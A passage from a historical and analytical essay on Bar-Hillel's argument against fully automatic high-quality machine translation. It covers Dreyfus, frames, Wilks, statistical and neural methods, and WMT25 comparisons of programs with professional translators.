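Hutchins writes that the report ended substantial American funding of MT for some twenty years and made the subject almost shameful. In *Science*, Nelson (1967) could name only a few institutions still working on it, including the University of Texas, Georgetown and the CIA. According to The Scientist's *Machine Translation Resurrected*, the National Science Foundation paid the field no further attention until 1985. But the decline had started before the report. The projects at Washington, Michigan and Harvard had ended by 1964, and Georgetown's received no funding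 after 1963. Bar-Hillel's criticism may have contributed to this early decline, but the committee's report is not evidence that it did.

### Bar-Hillel in 1971

The Air Force soon reopened the question by paying the University of Texas to find out whether fully automatic high-quality translation, in Bar-Hillel's sense, was a reasonable long-term goal. Winfred Lehmann and Rolf Stachowitz, who ran a machine translation project there, consulted about twenty specialists, and Bar-Hillel came to their conference in January 1971.

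Bar-Hillel wrote in *Some Reflections on the Present Outlook for High-Quality Machine Translation* that the ideal of matching a good human translator had "led to a dead end". A program would have to understand the text, which he now thought required more than knowing the sizes of things. It would also have to know who wrote the text, for what readers, in what situation, and what the writer expected those readers to know already. No theory of language dealt adequately with these matters, and he did not expect one soon.

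He also took back part of his definition, admitting that he had used "high quality" in "a much too absolute sense", because a translation can be good enough for one reader and useless to another. He added that an unsatisfactory program might become satisfactory if its user could ask it questions. He now considered low-quality automatic translation a substitute worth investigating, along with partnerships of people and machines, and made the user "the first and final judge" of how much quality to give up for speed. In 1960 he had been much more concerned with protecting readers from mistakes they could not see.

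At the conference Bar-Hillel disagreed with Michael Zarechnak, who was in charge of the Georgetown system at Oak Ridge. Zarechnak put its output at about 80% complete, and Bar-Hillel put it at 35 to 40%. Bar-Hillel thought five years of sustained linguistic work might add 15%, which would still not satisfy the sponsors. Lehmann and Stachowitz report that another participant explained the gap by saying that Bar-Hillel was judging how readable the output was, and Zarechnak how much information scientists got from it. Both numbers seem to be impressions, and neither is much evidence of whether a program could ever match a translator.

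Bar-Hillel still favoured further research, which he found intellectually respectable and possibly useful for information retrieval. Lehmann and Stachowitz went further and recommended support on the grounds that "quality translation can be achieved in the near future". They had a stake in that conclusion, and their participants had not agreed on what high quality was.

Their own analysis is also less hopeful than the recommendation. They describe five stages of program, which use in turn the dictionary, syntax, meaning, the surrounding text, and knowledge of the situation. The German sentence *Eisenhower folgte Truman* can mean that Eisenhower succeeded Truman or that he obeyed him. They assign it to the fifth stage, since translating it, like translating the box sentence, requires a fact about the world. They consider the fourth and fifth stages unattainable for the time being and hope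 that the third will be good enough for scientific texts. Settling for the third stage may have been sensible, but it meant giving up the standard Bar-Hillel had been arguing about.

### Dreyfus

Hubert Dreyfus taught philosophy at MIT when he wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) for the RAND Corporation. He thought that AI research, like alchemy, had mistaken some early successes for progress towards its goal, and translation was one of his examples. He argued that people have a tolerance for ambiguity that programs lack. They use the situation to understand a remark as precisely as they need to, without first working through all its possible meanings.

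Dreyfus developed this into a book, *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), and Oettinger, the former ALPAC member, wrote its preface. Dreyfus took from Bar-Hillel's 1960 report the point that early researchers had solved only the easy problems. He also discussed the report's box sentence and its point about the infinity of facts.

Dreyfus also credited Bar-Hillel with identifying, in a 1966 comment, what Dreyfus later called the "first step fallacy". Bar-Hillel complained that when AI researchers get a computer to do something a little, they assume that getting it to do the thing well only takes technical skill. This complaint resembles his earlier one about the "80% fallacy", but applies to AI in general. Dreyfus thought the 1966 complaint was too generous, because Bar-Hillel accepted that the first step was in the right direction.

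Dreyfus objected that Bar-Hillel's box argument moved from "impractical" to "impossible" without justification. If a machine lacks only facts, engineers might eventually find ways to store and search an enormous number of them, and the machine could derive the rest. On that view, Bar-Hillel had shown only that the computers and programs of his day could not do the job.

Dreyfus reached a stronger conclusion by denying that understanding a situation is a matter of having more facts. The sizes of boxes and pens matter in Bar-Hillel's sentence, but how they matter depends on whether the story is about a farm, a family or a conspiracy. A program could use further facts to work out the situation, but it would then need a way to tell which of those facts were relevant, and so on without end. Dreyfus thought people escape this regress because they are already in a situation, with bodies and purposes,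 before they start picking out facts.

Bar-Hillel's remark about fairy tales shows that he had seen part of this, but Dreyfus made relevance the central problem, which improved the argument. The regress is a problem only for a program that needs an explicit rule for every judgment of relevance, however, and it leaves open whether a machine could acquire that judgment in some other way.

AI researchers mostly agreed that programs needed world knowledge but disagreed about whether anyone could supply it. In his introduction to the collection *Semantic Information Processing* (1968), Marvin Minsky of MIT guessed that a machine would need about a hundred thousand pieces of knowledge to behave sensibly in ordinary situations, and that a million, properly organized, might make it very intelligent. He told readers who doubted these figures to multiply them by ten. Dreyfus answered that Minsky had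 passed over the hard part, which was organizing the knowledge.

Minsky's *A Framework for Representing Knowledge* (1974) was a later reply of sorts. It proposed that a program store its knowledge in "frames", one for each familiar kind of situation, such as a child's birthday party. Each frame would contain what one normally expects in that situation, so choosing the frame would also select the relevant facts.

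Ira Goldstein and Seymour Papert, also at MIT, defended this approach in *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge* (1977) with a story by Eugene Charniak, much like Bar-Hillel's example. A girl wants to buy Jack a kite for his birthday. Her friend tells her that Jack already has a kite and will make her take it back. "It" means the new kite, although Jack's old one was mentioned last, and readers can tell because they know how people return presents to shops. Goldstein and Papert concluded that programs should have such knowledge and that frames were a way to provide it.

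Dreyfus replied in the 1979 edition of his book that a frame's description of birthdays is true only if everything else is normal, and that nobody can list all the ways in which things might be abnormal. The program would also have to recognize which frame applied. These were serious difficulties, and Goldstein and Papert had no program with broad enough knowledge to show that frames could overcome them.

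## How have later translation programs fared against the argument?

For decades researchers tried to give translation programs hand-written knowledge of the world but succeeded only on a small scale, as Bar-Hillel had predicted. Programs that learn from large collections of text have done far better. In the field's main annual test in 2025, at least one program outscored professional translators in nine of fifteen language pairs. Bar-Hillel had considered machines that learn but ultimately rejected them.

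### Bar-Hillel on learning

Bar-Hillel (1953), in *Machine Translation*, wrote that accurate automatic translation would need storage for trillions of bits, programs that improve by learning, or some combination of the two. He expected neither soon, but his list of requirements has held up well. A trillion bits is 125 gigabytes, which now fits on a memory card. A large language model with 100 billion adjustable numbers, at 16 bits each, takes up 1.6 trillion bits, and it gets those numbers by learning.

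In 1960 he doubted that machines unable to learn would ever translate well, and thought it too early to judge the ones that could. By July 1962 he had made up his mind, and gave a lecture called "Why Machines Won't Learn to Translate Well". In it Bar-Hillel listed five things that a human translator needs:

- mastery of the language of the original
- mastery of the language of the translation
- general background knowledge
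- expertise in the subject
- intelligence

Bar-Hillel had never expected computers to have background knowledge or expertise, but he had once hoped that writers might unintentionally leave enough formal clues in their texts for a program to translate without either. Its output might then be indistinguishable from a translation by someone who understood the original. He said this was possible in principle, but "it just didn't turn out this way".

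The best-known learning program of the time played checkers. Its programmer had supplied the rules and a good set of strategies, so the program never had to discover a rule, and training only changed how it ranked the strategies. Some researchers hoped that computers would discover the rules of grammar by "induction" from large texts, but Bar-Hillel called induction "nothing but a magic word" here, because every attempt to formalize it had failed.

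Children master their language's grammar by the age of four or five, after hearing and speaking a few hundred thousand utterances at most. Bar-Hillel did not accept this as a counterexample, because he believed evolution has given the child's brain a special structure for language. He said people should forget about teaching a computer to construct grammars until someone could start it off in a state like a newborn's.

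Bar-Hillel was right about the checkers program. His reply about children is weaker, because it explains how a child can learn from so little language, and a machine can have vastly more. He at first limited his verdict to learning machines of known or foreseeable kinds, but in his conclusion he dropped the limit and called translation by learning machines "still-born".

### Writing the knowledge in by hand

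Wilks (1975), in *An Intelligent Analyzer and Understander of English*, described a working program that translated English into French using rough generalizations about the world. One of Wilks's examples was "The soldiers fired at the women, and we saw several of them fall." The choice of French pronoun may depend on whether "them" means the soldiers or the women. The generalization that hurt beings tend to fall down favors the women.

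The program described each meaning of a word using a stock of 70 basic elements, such as MAN (a human being), THING (a physical object) and STUFF (a substance). The descriptions included preferences, such as that the drinker be animate and the thing drunk be liquid. The program chose the interpretation that satisfied the most preferences, but it could still accept "My car drinks gasoline" if it found no better interpretation.

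Wilks (1979), in *Machine Translation and Artificial Intelligence*, worked out on paper how the method would handle Bar-Hillel's sentence:

1. The dictionary describes a playpen as something that normally contains children, and a writing pen as something that normally contains liquid.
2. The program forms two candidates, "box in playpen" and "box in writing pen".
3. It compares the box with the normal contents of each. A box is a THING. A child is a MAN, which the system counts as a kind of THING, while ink is STUFF, which it does not.
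4. The box is therefore more like a child than like ink, and the program chooses the playpen.

An inkstand is a THING too, so the method correctly interprets Bar-Hillel's variant with the inkstand. It also correctly interprets "The ink is in the pen", on which the Cambridge thesaurus method fails. But a cartridge is also a THING, so the same rules would take the pen in "The cartridge is in the pen" to be a playpen. Wilks rejected a numerical scale of sizes as ad hoc, and without sizes the method cannot tell a cartridge from a toy box. Wilks agreed that nobody could represent all human knowledge, and claimed only that a limited amount, applied by general rules, would relieve some of the difficulty Bar-Hillel raised.

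Sergei Nirenburg, whose research group built translation programs around a hand-written model of the world, took a similar position. In *Bar Hillel and Machine Translation*, Nirenburg (1996) accepted that a complete model was unattainable but argued that an incomplete one could still be useful. This is a good reply to the demand for a universal encyclopedia, because human translators' knowledge is incomplete too, and Bar-Hillel had set the standard at the average translator's quality. But the reply depended on a program having enough knowledge to reach that standard on ordinary texts, and no program did.

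Elliott Macklovitch, who was developing aids for translators in Canada, spoke at the same symposium in June 1995. Macklovitch (1996), in *The Future of MT is Now and Bar-Hillel was (almost entirely) Right*, knew of no estimate that put machine translation's share of the world market above 5%, and thought even that figure generous. Programs were already cheap and readily available, so price did not explain the low share. In most cases the output needed so much correction that using it was too expensive. The exceptions were programs for very narrow subjects, such as Canada's METEO for weather forecasts, and cases where readers would accept a poor translation. Programs that could reason about the world worked only in toy domains. Macklovitch allowed that these programs might have proved Bar-Hillel wrong "in a narrow sense", which is why the title says "almost".

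This was a fair assessment of 1995. Macklovitch also predicted that fully automatic translation would contribute only marginally "for many, many years to come", but the evidence for this was weaker because it came mostly from programs written by hand. Work on statistical translation had already begun. Nirenburg doubted it would succeed, since language is open-ended and translated texts were scarce, but saw a worrying precedent in chess, where the best programs used little knowledge of strategy yet consistently beat programs built on it. Nirenburg wrote that if statistical translation succeeded, it might beat rule-based programs in the same way.

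### How a program learns which "pen" is meant

A statistical program learns from a large collection of texts and their human translations. In the classic version, a program translating an English sentence *e* into French looks for the French sentence *f* that gives the highest value of

P(*f*) × P(*e* | *f*)

The program uses French texts to estimate P(*f*), which measures how plausible *f* is as French. It uses the translated texts to estimate P(*e* | *f*), which measures how likely the English is as a translation of *f*.

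For "The box was in the pen", the program has to compare *stylo*, a writing pen, with *parc*, a playpen. Because *parc* is also the ordinary French word for a park, it rarely corresponds to "pen", so P(*e* | *f*) is lower with *parc*. But P(*f*) is probably higher, since French texts probably mention things *dans le parc* much more often than things *dans le stylo*. The program might then print the right word because so many French sentences are about parks. The toy in the first sentence of the story would usually make no difference, since these programs mostly translated one sentence at a time.

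A program that uses nearby words can do better. Centrone, Perini Brogi and Reifberger (2024), in *Machine Translation*, give the example "He saw her duck. She was afraid of the football hitting her." In their illustration, the word "football" raises the probability of the French verb for ducking to 0.9 and leaves 0.1 for the bird.

Neural machine translation replaces the separate tables of probabilities with one network. The network represents each word as a list of numbers, called a vector, and revises the vector in the light of the other words. In the transformer, the design behind most current systems, it computes three further vectors for each word: a query, a key and a value. To revise "pen", it compares the query *q* of "pen" with the key *k_j* of every word *j* in the text and gives that word the weight

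a_j = exp(q·k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q·k_m / √d)

where *d* is the length of the vectors and the sum runs over all the words. It then adds up the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. If q·k_j / √d is 2 for "toy" and 0 for "was", "toy" gets about seven times as much weight. The vector for "pen" then carries information from "toy", and also from "box" and "in". After many rounds of this, the network gives a probability to each possible next word of the translation, and *parc* should come out ahead of *stylo*.

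Nobody programs the two meanings of "pen" into the network. During training, a procedure takes a sentence and its translation and adjusts the network's numbers slightly to make the words of the translation more probable. A large language model gets most of its training by predicting the next word of ordinary text, which is far more plentiful than translated text. This removed much of the shortage that Nirenburg had worried about. Training on stories about toddlers, shop pages listing playpen dimensions and advice on refilling a fountain pen adjusts the same set of numbers. Facts that Bar-Hillel expected someone to enter in an encyclopedia can therefore influence a translation without anyone entering them.

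### Tests of ambiguous words

Neural translation programs became fluent long before they became reliable on sentences like Bar-Hillel's. *The Box is in the Pen* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduced 1,200 test items, each with a sentence that takes common sense to interpret, a correct translation and an incorrect one. The programs picked the correct translation 60.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and scored only 31% on the consistency of their reasoning. Language models of the time, such as GPT-2, were somewhat better at telling the translations apart but scored below 72%.

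Farrell (2024), in *You, human*, had three programs translate Bar-Hillel's story into Italian. GPT-4 translated "pen" as *penna*, the writing tool, while Google Translate and DeepL both used *recinto*, an enclosure such as a sheep pen. *Recinto* is the right choice between Bar-Hillel's two meanings, though a toy box would not normally be in a sheep pen. One attempt per program is weak evidence of how reliable they were, and stronger models have since replaced GPT-4. The story is also a poor test now because models may have trained on the many books and articles that include it with its explanation.

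New sentences make a better test. The DiBiMT benchmark uses about 600 examples to check whether programs choose the right meaning of ambiguous words when translating from English into five other languages. Researchers have tested large language models on it since 2023. In some later work, models write out reasoning steps before they translate. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this helps when the right translation depends on the surrounding text. It also cites a finding that reasoning models do better than ordinary language models on specialized and semantically complex texts, especially long ones.

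### Comparisons with human translators

Bar-Hillel's standard was the average quality of a qualified translator's work, so the most direct evidence comes from comparing whole texts. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs the field's main annual test. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report on 60 systems, many of them large language models, in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. The texts were new, and the organizers chose difficult ones for news, speech and social media. For most of the 16 language pairs with human evaluation, annotators marked the errors in each passage and gave it a score out of 100. They scored professional translations the same way, which made the programs' scores easier to interpret.

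| Language pair | Human translation | Best program |
|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 |
| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 |
| English to Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 |

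Fifteen of the language pairs included a human translation. At least one program scored significantly higher than the human in nine of them, and the human scored significantly higher than every program in five. In the remaining pair, English to Korean, the human and the two best programs did not differ significantly in score. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best program overall.

The organizers warn that the professional translations made for the test contain errors and are not checked as a published or sworn translation would be. Annotators' tastes may also have affected the scores. The correlation between annotators was 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic, but only 0.36 for Russian and 0.23 for Chinese, two of the pairs where programs did best. The exact margins are therefore doubtful, but these problems less easily explain the same result in nine pairs. Bar-Hillel also asked only for average professional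 quality.

Results also varied with the kind of text. Speech was hardest, probably because the programs worked from automatic transcripts that contained mistakes. The best English-to-Estonian program scored 71.0 on speech and 96.8 on fiction. The fiction score doesn't show that novels are easy to translate, because the English fiction was two chapters of one amateur story, which the organizers had not selected for difficulty, and counting errors can miss a flat style. Programs still have serious trouble with languages that have little text to learn from. Translations into Maasai were largely unusable, and programs often produced Swahili instead. Even the human translation into Maasai scored under 10.

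*REBEAL* (2026) compares human translations with the output of programs from the same year in several earlier WMT tests, and concludes that the human translations are no longer the best. In the larger 2026 test, according to *In the Blind* (2026), annotators marked 561,481 errors in the output of 48 systems, about half of them major. That test is less useful for this comparison because it had no independent human translations. WMT (2026) planned to leave many language pairs without a human version, and encouraged translators to post-edit machine output when preparing the others. Its instructions for a companion task (WMT, 2026) confirm that any reference translations would be post-edited or automatically selected machine output.

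### Smooth mistakes and post-editors

Bar-Hillel's warning about smooth but wrong output applies more to these programs than to those of his own day, since their mistakes usually appear in fluent prose. Farrell gives the example of *Monty Python's Life of Brian*, which is titled *Brian di Nazareth* in Italian. When translating a sentence about the film into English, GPT-4 repeatedly failed to restore the original title. A reader who sees "Brian of Nazareth" has no reason to suspect a mistake.

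The computer scientist Ernest Davis has collected other failures in *Machine Translate fails on simple sentences*, starting with Davis (2016) and adding ChatGPT in 2023. Davis warns that the collection is not a benchmark, because it began with sentences chosen for defeating Google Translate. It proves that such mistakes happened but not how often. The WMT data for 2026 don't show how often either, because annotators recorded how serious each error was but not its type, so nobody can count the wrong word meanings among the half a million errors.

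Automatic scoring can hide mistakes as well. One program in the 2025 test, Shy-hunyuan-MT, came first in the automatic ranking for every language pair but one. Human annotators ranked it considerably lower. Kocmi and colleagues suggest this was because its developers had used similar automatic scores to train it.

People therefore still check machine translations where mistakes matter. Farrell, a translator who also teaches post-editing at a university in Milan, argues that clients overestimate what the programs can do without a person. The WMT organizers' use of post-editing shows that it is an accepted way to produce a translation good enough to measure others against. Neither point establishes what share of professional work still needs post-editing. The fact that an editor checks a translation is also weak evidence that the program fell short of Bar-Hillel's standard, since publishers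 employ people to check human translators too.

### World knowledge or word statistics?

Farrell does not think that choosing *recinto* shows any awareness of size. Programs have access only to the surrounding words, whereas people also know the situation. To show that people can translate using words alone, Farrell gave readers sentences in coded English and coded Italian and asked them to translate a new one, "The red book is on the table". Most people succeed by matching patterns, without understanding either coded language.

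The puzzle shows that someone can translate a simple sentence without understanding it. It is less persuasive about a program that translates whole articles it has never seen, where patterns repeat less neatly. The film title is not strong evidence either, because a person who had never heard of the film would make the same mistake unless they looked it up. The 2020 results support Farrell better, because those programs wrote fluently but did little better than chance on tests of common sense. Fluency therefore does not require much knowledge of the world.

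Bar-Hillel's story cannot settle the question, because the word "toy" already suggests a playpen. Pairs like "The ink is in the pen" and "The inkstand is in the pen" would make a better test, because word association favours the writing pen in both. If a program reliably handled many new pairs like these, it would be hard to deny that it had the relevant information in some form. The gains from written reasoning also suggest that these models can use the text to work out an answer as well as match familiar phrases.

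Centrone and colleagues doubt that the contrast is so sharp. Like Masterman in 1959, they follow Wittgenstein in looking for a word's meaning in its use. On this view, a program that learns how people use words from enormous numbers of texts learns a large part of what there is to know about meaning. They think the programs' success calls Dreyfus's critique into question, "at least from a purely behaviourist perspective", that is, if we judge only by the output.

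Bar-Hillel would not have accepted good output as proof of understanding. In the 1962 lecture he mentioned human translators who had not understood their texts and had not always been found out. But his forecast was about the quality of translations, so a program that reached a human translator's standard using only formal clues would refute it as well as one that understood the text.
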